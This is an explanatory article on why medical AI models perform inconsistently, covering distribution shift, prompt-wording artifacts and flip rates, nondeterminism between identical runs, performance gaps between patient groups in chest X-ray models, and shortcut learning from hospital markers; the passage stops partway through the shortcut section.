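# Why medical AI models perform inconsistently: distribution shift and prompt artifacts

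## How medical AI models are tested and what makes their results vary

Medical AI models are programs that estimate something about a patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk or the urgency of care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025). A model that does well in one hospital or on one exam may do badly in another hospital, or give a different answer when the same case is worded differently. The first failure comes from distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, such as different patients, equipment or record-keeping habits. The second comes from a prompt artifact, which is a feature of the input text or the requested answer format that carries no clinical information but changes the model's output.

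### The systems and their tests

Risk models take entries from a health record, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and return a probability. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of QRISK, which is already in use and estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease. Image classifiers, such as ARDA, which looks for diabetic eye disease, take a scan or photograph and return a score for each finding. Large language models (LLMs) such as GPT-4 generate text from text, and vision-language models (VLMs) such as Google's MedGemma also take images. Distribution shift can affect all of these models. Prompt artifacts mostly affect LLMs and VLMs, because a risk model with a fixed list of inputs has no prompt to reword.

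Developers fit a model to past cases with known outcomes (the training data) and set other cases aside as a held-out test. The held-out cases usually come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training data, so a good score mainly shows that the model has learned that setting. External validation is a harder test that runs the finished model on data from a site that supplied none of the training data. With language models, even the held-out test is uncertain, because the training text may have included public exam questions. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) therefore added 90 unpublished rare-disease cases to their exam questions in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*.

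Four measures recur in the results of such tests.

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | It flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis: 80% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag | It leaves 810 of 900 patients without sepsis unflagged: 90% |
| AUROC | Probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect) | At 0.85, the patient with sepsis gets the higher score in 85 of 100 random pairs |
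| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Of 50 patients with a predicted risk of 0.8, about 40 turn out to have sepsis |

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the score at which the model raises an alarm, and moving that threshold raises one while lowering the other. AUROC needs no threshold, but it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, even if the original predictions were accurate and the new ones were wrong by a factor of two. Guan and colleagues describe a study that followed models of acute kidney injury for nine years, during which the models' ranking held up but their calibration worsened.

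### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write X for what the model receives and Y for what it should predict. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution of patient features X and disease Y can be written in two ways. P(X)P(Y|X) combines how common each set of features is with the chance of disease among patients who have it. P(Y)P(X|Y) combines how common the disease is with how features are distributed among patients with and without it. A predictive model in effect estimates P(Y|X) at the training site. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

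In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic holding for both. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that this shift may do no harm if the model is flexible and has captured P(Y|X) correctly. A model that is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, fits best where most of the training patients lie. Reweighting the training cases to resemble the new population can improve such a model.

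In prevalence shift, the share of patients with the condition, P(Y), changes, for example during an outbreak, but the condition looks the same in those who have it, so P(X|Y) stays fixed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes prevalence shift as the natural assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Researchers can also create a prevalence shift by over-representing a rare disease in the training data so that the model sees enough of it. In either case, they can correct the predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule if they know the new prevalence.

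Prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X). For example, the same cough is more likely to indicate influenza during an epidemic than in summer. Unlike concept shift, prevalence shift doesn't change how influenza presents.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same input can correspond to a different outcome. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays, where a radiologist who would have labelled certain patchy, hazy areas in the lungs bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might label them COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In problems where the disease produces the inputs, the survey also classifies a change in P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, as concept shift. By this definition, a new scanner that renders the same tumour differently causes concept shift. Butler and colleagues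 prefer to call this kind of change "anti-causal features shift".

Papers name these shifts inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. "Label shift" and "prior probability shift" usually mean prevalence shift, but *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which most other authors would call concept shift.

Butler and colleagues say that mixtures of different kinds of distribution shift are more common than not in healthcare, and they use a hypothetical case to show how statistics alone can mislead. In this case, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently, treat this as covariate shift and reweight the data, which barely helps. The change in P(X) came from the hospitals' different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient,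 so the remedy is to recalibrate the measurements. Similar changes can also build up at a single site as patients, devices and guidelines change. Distribution shift that develops over time is called drift.

### Prompt artifacts as a failed invariance

A medical AI model should give the same answer when a case is reworded without changing its clinical content, such as when "myocardial infarction" is replaced with "heart attack". Formally, f(r(x)) = f(x), where f is the model, x is the case and r is any such rewording. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, call this property semantic invariance. A model that changes its answer lacks this property, regardless of which answer was right.

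Unfamiliar wording can be described as a covariate shift in the text, because the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between case and correct answer stays the same. It is still useful to distinguish prompt artifacts from distribution shift, which is a property of populations and may change the correct answer. Measuring how much distribution shift harms performance normally requires many patients with known outcomes, whereas comparing a model's answers to two prompts about a single patient can reveal a prompt artifact, even when the diagnosis is unknown.

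Testing a model with reworded questions works only if the rewording preserves the meaning, which is hard to guarantee. "Patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" differ by one word, and Alkaeed and colleagues warn that the usual automatic measures of text similarity may score them as close. They therefore keep a rewording only if each version logically implies the other, with a language model as a second check and a clinician auditing the results. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a benchmark of reworded questions about chest X-rays, counts two questions as equivalent only if they would have the same yes/no answer for every possible X-ray. Its automated judge rejected 93.3% of the candidates that rearranged a negation. Without such a filter, a study will count correct answers to a changed question as failures.

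### Flip rate, agreement and what accuracy hides

The flip rate is the share of cases whose output changes when only a clinically irrelevant feature of the input changes. When each case has several paraphrases, flips can be counted per question, where a question counts if any of its paraphrases changes the answer, or per paraphrase. Sadanandan and Behzadan define a flip per question, but their main results give the rate per paraphrase. The two rates can differ greatly. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, a question with four paraphrases would have an 18.5% chance of flipping (1 − 0.95⁴). Comparing flip rates across studies therefore requires knowing which rate each study reports.

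Accuracy is a poor measure of consistency. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question about each of 100 patients, asked in two wordings, and gets 90 right with each wording. A patient's two answers differ only when one is right and the other wrong. If the model gets the same 10 patients wrong both times, no answers flip between wordings. If it gets 10 different patients wrong each time, 20 answers flip. At this accuracy, the flip rate is 20% minus twice the share of patients the model gets wrong with both wordings, or 18% if the errors are independent.

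A medical AI model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on 158 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, before and after a small amount of extra training. The number of answers that flipped when the question was rephrased fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), while the number of correct answers fell from 133 to 130. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the training did nothing or did slight harm.

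When there are more than two wordings, researchers often report agreement instead of flips. Raw agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match, averaged over cases; with two wordings it is simply one minus the flip rate. Fleiss' kappa corrects this for luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from random answers in the same overall proportions. If two wordings agree on 90% of patients and half of all answers are "yes", random answers would match half the time, so κ = (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. On a common scale, values from 0.6 to 0.8 count as substantial agreement and values above 0.8 as almost perfect.

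If agreement stays at 90% but 95% of all answers are "no", chance agreement rises to 0.905 and κ drops to about −0.05, even though the model contradicts itself as often as before. *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting* reports an example from repeated runs. GPT-4 gave three identical answers in 84.2% of cases, yet its weighted kappa was −0.005 because nearly all the answers fell into one category. Raw agreement has the opposite weakness, since a model that answers "no" to everything scores 100%. It makes sense to report both measures, along with how often the model gives each answer.

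A model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank grey images, MedGemma-27B still gave its original answer to 85.0% of questions about whether a finding was present. Its flip rate on those questions was only 9.4%, presumably in part because it was answering from the text alone. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped more (18.2%) and depended more on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan interpret this as a trade-off between consistency and attention to the image, but their data support that only weakly. In their main results for images from the same hospital, which count flips per paraphrase, MedGemma-4B flipped less often than MedGemma-27B (6.7% against 10.6%).

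Some of what looks like sensitivity to wording may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and found that much of the variation shrank when another language model judged the answers by meaning, rather than a program using rigid matching. This explanation applies mostly to free-text answers, and much less to cases where a model's answer has clearly changed from "yes" to "no".

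### Random variation between identical runs

A risk model or image classifier returns practically the same score every time it receives the same input, but a language model's output often varies. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so identical prompts should give identical text.

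Identical prompts often produce different outputs, even at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and got distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs from gpt-4o-mini and 9% from the smaller llama3.1-8b. Computers round as they add, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing patient identifiers from clinical notes, attributes the variation to this rounding together with the cloud provider's routing of requests across different hardware. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from the company Thinking Machines Lab that instead identifies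 the main cause as varying server load, which changes how many requests the server processes together and, like the rounding and routing, is outside the user's control.

Responses can differ in wording but give the same answer, so studies that score the answers are more informative. In *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5...*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models 300 multiple-choice questions about eye disease, three times under each of two prompts. Agreement between identical runs ranged from κ = 0.966 for GPT-o3 to 0.668 for GPT-5. GPT-5's accuracy was 69.2% under one prompt and 69.0% under the other. They conclude from accuracy figures like these that prompting has a limited effect on closed questions, but nearly equal totals cannot show that, because the model may well have got different questions right under each prompt. In *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4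 thinking*, a newer model, ChatGPT-5.4 Thinking, was still inconsistent, with kappas between 0.754 and 0.808 on the four papers of a laboratory-medicine exam.

Models can also give inconsistent answers about images. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* reports a test in which models received the same chest X-rays with the same prompt three times. For breathing tubes, the mean kappa, a measure of agreement between runs, was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the study, the providers' default settings, including temperature, may explain the gap. If so, it may have little to do with the models themselves.

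The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical software defines repeatability as agreement under the same conditions and reproducibility as agreement under different, pre-specified conditions. Shyr and colleagues measured both for three language models, running every combination of case and prompt 100 times, and found that neither tracked diagnostic accuracy. But their prompts asked for different styles of reasoning (intuitive, analytic, Bayesian), so their reproducibility scores do not isolate the effect of changing only a prompt's form.

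To attribute a changed answer to wording, an experimenter first has to know how often the answer changes with no edit at all. Attributing it to a particular edit also requires a comparison with edits that should not matter. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 919 exam vignettes. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender was swapped, but it also did so 14.1% of the time when a single sentence was paraphrased, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias. A second experiment tested four kinds of edit on 100 vignettes, with two models and three triage questions, for a total of 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the edit changed answers more than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 its effect could not be distinguished from that of an ordinary paraphrase. With only 100 vignettes, the experiment could easily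 have missed a modest real effect, so the result does not rule out bias. But a flip rate from one run of each wording, with nothing to compare it to, is weak evidence about what caused the flips.

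## Changes in who the patients are

A trained model applies the same calculation to every patient, but its measured performance still changes when the patient population does. At a new site, the condition may be rarer, the patients may be more alike, or more of them may belong to a group for which the model makes more errors. Each change affects different performance measures, and some of these changes make a sound model look faulty.

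### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

For example, a hospital and a general practice might each use the same model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on 1,000 patients. At the hospital, 20% of the patients have the condition, compared with 2% at the general practice.

| | Hospital (20%) | General practice (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 160 | 16 |
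| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Share of unflagged patients who have the condition | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

True alarms fall by a factor of ten, because only patients with the condition can produce them. False alarms rise slightly, because the practice has more patients without it. Staff used to two in three alarms being real at the hospital would find only one in seven real at the practice. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are identical in both places, so anyone comparing only those measures would miss the difference.

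Predicted probabilities go wrong for the same reason. The correction by Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The first factor on the right measures how much more common a patient's features are among people with the condition than among people without it. The second factor is the prior odds, which depend only on prevalence. In a pure prevalence shift only the prior odds change, so the corrected prediction is:

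new odds = predicted odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 at the hospital and 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204 at the practice, a ratio of about 0.082. A predicted risk of 50% at the hospital means odds of 1. Multiplying by this ratio gives odds of 0.082 at the practice, or a risk of about 7.5%. The same calculation lowers the hospital's 67% (odds of 2) to the 14% in the table.

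The correction works only if patients with the condition are similar at the hospital and the practice, and patients without it are similar too. This is often not the case. Butler and colleagues point out that hospital patients are usually sicker or have already been referred by a GP, while primary care patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease. Early disease is harder to detect. Patients without the condition may also differ, since those in hospital more often have another illness that resembles it.

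Suppose the model's sensitivity at the practice is 60% and its specificity is 95%. The model flags 12 of the 20 patients with the condition and 49 of the 980 without it, so about 20% of its alarms are correct, compared with the 14% that the correction predicts. Clinicians call this change in sensitivity and specificity between patient groups the spectrum effect. It is common enough that *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) cites it as a limit on its theory. Systematic reviews of diagnostic models show that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

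The correction can also do harm when the features cause the outcome, as they often do in prognosis. Consider a model that predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack from diabetes status alone, and correctly gives 20% for patients with diabetes and 5% for everyone else. If a tenth of a GP's patients have diabetes, 6.5% of all the GP's patients will have a heart attack within ten years. At a diabetes clinic, where every patient has diabetes, the figure is 20%. This is a covariate shift, and the model's predictions are still right. Someone who saw the higher rate, assumed a prevalence shift and applied the correction would raise every clinic patient's predicted risk from 20% to 47%.

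### Why AUROC depends on the mix of patients

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and patients with similar risks are hard to rank. For example, half the patients at one clinic might have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk, while at a second clinic the two risks are 25% and 35%. At both clinics, 30% of patients go on to have the outcome. A model that gives every patient exactly the right risk is perfectly calibrated at both, but its AUROC is 0.74 at the first and 0.56 at the second, counting ties as half. No other model with the same information could rank the second clinic's patients better.

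Van Amsterdam generalizes this into an account of how case mix, the range of patients a clinic sees, affects performance. In prognosis, features such as age and cholesterol help cause the later outcome, so a different case mix is a covariate shift, under which calibration holds but the AUROC can rise or fall. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the features, so a different case mix is a prevalence shift, under which sensitivity, specificity and AUROC hold but calibration fails. Calibration in prognosis is guaranteed to hold only if the model was perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient to begin with and every kind of patient at the new clinic was represented in the training data.

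Van Amsterdam checked this on real models using a published review of cardiovascular prediction models, which included 1,170 external validations with an AUROC that could be compared with the original. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The review also contained no calibration figures, so the calibration half of the prediction remains untested.

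The theory implies that if a model's AUROC and calibration both hold at a new hospital, the most likely explanation is that the patients there closely resemble the original ones. The test then reveals little about how the model would perform on different patients. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, which tested models of cancer recurrence across six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. All the patients had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Calibration tended to be worse when the two patient cohorts being compared differed more, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

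These were prognostic models, whose calibration should hold when case mix changes. It did not, probably because more than case mix had changed. Bertsimas and colleagues included outcomes as well as patient features in their measure of difference, and they list reasons why P(Y|X) itself might vary between hospitals, such as standards of care or tumour genetics that the records leave out. Such a missing variable makes a difference between patients look like concept shift, because two patients with identical records have different risks when the unrecorded part of their disease differs.

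When a model's AUROC drops at a new site, researchers can estimate how much of the drop the case mix explains. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) proposes drawing the curve that the new patients would produce if every predicted risk were correct, the same calculation that gave the 0.74 and 0.56 above. It then compares this curve with the one the patients actually produce. Both curves describe the same patients, so a mismatch points to miscalibration. In one hypothetical scenario, case mix and miscalibration together lowered the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.584. The expected curve had moved closer to chance, and the actual curve didn't match it.

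### Gaps between groups of patients

A model's performance can also differ between groups at a single hospital. If a group has few training examples, the model mostly learns the majority's patterns. The disease may present differently between groups. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because breast density differs. The training labels may also be less accurate for some groups. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in women, a model trained on their records will learn to miss it too.

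Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues brought these gaps to wide attention in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They trained classifiers on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined (707,626 images in total): MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They focused on the label "no finding", which means the X-ray shows no disease. A false positive for this label means the model classified an ill patient as healthy, so they called its rate the underdiagnosis rate.

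In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. The model was also less likely to report disease in healthy patients from these groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of a directed bias, because noise would have raised both kinds of error. The pattern was different in the NIH collection, where men and patients over 80 had the highest underdiagnosis rates, although the older group was very small.

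Newer studies still find gaps, but the size and direction of these gaps depend on the disease and the measure. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) on CheXpertPlus, a more richly annotated version of CheXpert, and tested it on 22,281 images.

| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
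|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 60 and over | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Male | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Female | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| White | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Black | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Asian | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Age makes the largest difference to AUROC. A shortage of training examples is unlikely to be the reason, since patients over 60 supplied more than half of the test images and presumably a similar share of the training images. That explanation better fits the results in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where the model did worst on the youngest and oldest patients, who were under-represented in its training data. The model also did better on male than female patients in every dataset.

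The table shows a different pattern for race. The model ranks Black and White patients about equally well, but at the shared threshold it detects a larger share of disease in Black patients and also raises more false alarms for them. This is the reverse of the underdiagnosis in the 2021 study. One possible explanation is a difference in prevalence. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports cardiomegaly in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients in CheXpert. If a model can infer race from the image, training for accuracy will push it to factor in each group's prevalence. That raises the scores of all Black patients, ill or healthy, which increases sensitivity and lowers specificity.

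Models seem able to infer race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays without disease labels. They could identify Black patients from its internal features with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists did only slightly better than guessing on the same images.

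CheXzero learned without disease labels but still performed unevenly across patient groups. Across 48 findings in a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 points for 45. The largest gaps may be unreliable because some findings had barely more than 100 images. The 100-point age gap for tracheostomy tubes, for example, is based on 163 images in total. The last stage of training does not seem to determine these gaps either. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared several adapters, small components that fit a pre-trained model to a particular task, and found that the choice of adapter had no consistent effect on gaps between groups.

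Sex, age and race are also only the groups that hospitals record, so Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across the recorded ones. They argue that prevalence alone cannot explain this variation, because sensitivity, which does not depend directly on prevalence, ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

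The method itself produces part of the spread, however. The algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the groups, and the worst group consisted almost entirely of images that the model had called positive, so its sensitivity was bound to be near 1 and its specificity near 0 (here 0.98 and 0.02). It was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images. The method seems more useful for deciding where to investigate than for measuring the size of the gaps. For instance, two groups contained many patients with tubes and other support devices, but the model's sensitivity was 0.39 in one and 0.15 in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference.

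### The dispute over what causes the gaps

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the design of the 2021 study could not show that the models were biased. Their first objection is that the groups differ in age and disease. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. With a single threshold for everyone, this difference alone can raise the false-positive rate among the young, even if every label is correct. The same gap would appear if doctors overlooked disease in young women. Developers can deal with a difference in prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, but they can correct wrong labels only by having the images relabeled.

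Their second objection is that the test data came from the same source as the training data and so shared any errors in it. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors recorded 30 of them as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes matches every label, so it shows no gap and looks fair. A model that correctly finds all 100 appears to raise 30 false alarms, which makes it look biased.

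Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already warned that their labels were not an unbiased ground truth. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. They concluded that the models were probably adding to a bias already present in medical care, whereas Bernhardt and colleagues argue only that these data cannot show whether the models were fair.

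Jones and colleagues describe pairs of situations that look identical in a dataset, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, and a model that reads brain scans should use that fact. In a set of skin-lesion images, however, cancer may appear more common in one racial group only because poorer access to dermatologists affects which of the group's members appear in the data. Training a model to ignore group membership could help with the skin images but would make the brain-scan model worse. Telling the two situations apart requires knowing how the patients came to be in the dataset.

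Even when nothing is wrong with the model or the labels, a model may perform worse in some groups because the disease is harder to predict in them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that even the best possible model will not in general perform equally well across groups, for the same reason that the perfectly calibrated model above had different AUROCs at two clinics. Equal performance is therefore a poor definition of fairness when the groups differ.

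Researchers have proposed using matched comparisons to find the cause of a performance gap between a subgroup and the whole population. To study patients over 60, for example, an investigator reweights the whole population to match the over-60s' distribution of features, then compares performance in the two groups. If the gap disappears, the difference in features explains it. If the gap disappears when the investigator instead matches the share of patients with the disease, the difference in prevalence explains it.

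Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make a fault that developers could fix look like a natural difference between groups. For example, a model might read X-rays of patients with pacemakers badly because it saw few of them in training. Older patients would then get worse results because they are more likely to have pacemakers. Matching on features would remove this gap, because the model does equally badly on anyone with a pacemaker. The paper also did not test the method on medical data, as its real data came from the US census.

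Some experiments partly separate the effect of case mix from other causes of performance gaps between patient groups. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) resampled the test sets of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to correct for differences in population and prevalence between groups. The gaps by race and sex shrank but did not disappear, so case mix explains only part of them in these two datasets.

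Faulty labels may explain the remainder. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz (2025) used mammograms classified by breast density and deliberately mislabelled images from one group of patients. In one version, the mislabelled group was the majority and the model could distinguish it from the other patients. The model detected 89.8% of the group's true positives when the researchers set its threshold with correctly labelled images, but only 51.8% when they set it with mislabelled ones. Much of the harm therefore came from the choice of threshold, and using a modest number of carefully checked labels at that step might prevent it. The experiment did not measure how common such mislabelling is in real data.

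*From Detection to Mitigation* looked for label noise in CheXpert by checking how often radiologists disagreed about images from each group. Disagreement was low and fairly even across groups, though it differed somewhat more by age, so the paper infers that label noise is probably not a major cause of the performance gaps. That inference is reasonable for random errors, but it doesn't cover errors that all the radiologists share, because doctors who overlook the same sign in the same patients will agree with each other.

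The gaps the paper reports are also hard to interpret. One is an 8.7-point gap by race in the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are true at different thresholds. Random guessing scores about the prevalence of the disease on this measure, so groups with different disease rates will tend to get different scores even from a model that treats them alike.

To test whether some groups are just harder to diagnose, Yang, Liu and colleagues gave CheXzero and three radiologists the same 666 images from CheXpert. On three findings, CheXzero did about as well as the radiologists or better overall, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups. If images from some groups were inherently harder to read, the radiologists should have had similar gaps, so this result is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. However, the reference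 diagnoses also came from radiologists, who may miss the same things as the three tested. The sample is also small. About 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would contain only about 36 such images.

On current evidence, case mix explains part of the performance gaps, but no one has measured how much of the rest comes from bad labels, poorly fitted models or real differences in how difficult the cases are. The best way to distinguish these three causes would be to use diagnoses confirmed by something other than a reading of the same image, such as a biopsy or a later scan.

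### Whether a fair model stays fair at another hospital

Developers who find a performance gap between patient groups can often close it at their own site. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether these fixes hold when a model is used elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnostic task, the patient attribute and the training method, and tested them on five other chest X-ray datasets. They counted a model as fair if it failed to diagnose ill patients at equal rates across groups.

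At the original site, standard training left a gap of about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults in how often the model missed cardiomegaly. Methods that give more weight to the worst-served group or remove demographic information from the model's features closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. Models with a high AUROC at the original site generally also had a high one at new sites, but their fairness carried over much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute, models that were fairer at the original site tended to be less fair at new sites, and in another 3 the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation between fairness at the original and new sites ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, to −0.50 for collapsed lung, with sex and race combined.

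In one example, a model trained on CheXpert to recognise "no finding" had nearly identical underdiagnosis rates for men and women on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The two rates had been nearly equal in one patient population, and the move to another changed them by different amounts.

The cause of these changes is less clear. "No finding" applies to 10.0% of images in CheXpert and 39.8% in MIMIC-CXR, so the two collections differ in prevalence, labelling or both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also set thresholds using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are true and depends on prevalence. Some of the lost fairness may therefore come from the threshold, which a hospital can adjust using its own data, rather than from what the model learned.

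Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, the models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller fairness gaps on average than the models that had been fairest on the original data. The amount of demographic information in a model's features was therefore a better guide than its original fairness gap for developers who must choose a model before seeing the new site. This may be because a model that relies on demographics, like one that relies on signals from a particular hospital or scanner, depends on correlations that hold only where it was trained. But the result is an average over four chest X-ray labels, and discarding information about age would make predictions of Alzheimer's disease worse.

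Closing the gap in error rates also involves a trade-off with calibration at the original site. For "no finding", the models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 when the groups were defined by age. When a condition is more common in one group, an imperfect model generally cannot equalize both. Accurate probabilities require higher average scores for the group with more disease, and at a shared threshold those higher scores tend to produce different error rates. A hospital that wants trustworthy risk estimates for every group may therefore have to accept unequal rates of missed disease or set a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that separate thresholds are impractical because small groups have too few patients to set one reliably and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds.

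## Image models that recognise the hospital instead of the disease

An X-ray or a tissue slide carries traces of where it was made as well as signs of disease. Hospitals use different scanners and staining chemicals, they position patients differently, and radiographers place small metal letters in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side. If disease is more common at one hospital than another, these traces predict the diagnosis. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A model that relies on a shortcut can do very well on held-out images from the same hospitals and badly on images from other hospitals.

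### How training produces a shortcut

Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The penalty doesn't depend on which part of the image the model used. A developer might pool 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 40% of patients have pneumonia, with 1,000 from hospital B, where 5% do.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
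|---|---|---|---|
| With pneumonia | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Without pneumonia | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |

A model that uses only the overall rate predicts a 22.5% risk for every patient and has an average penalty of 0.533. A model that predicts 40% or 5% based on the hospital's marker lowers the penalty to 0.436 without using the lungs. The marker is probably also easier to learn, because it looks much the same on every image from A, while pneumonia looks different from patient to patient.

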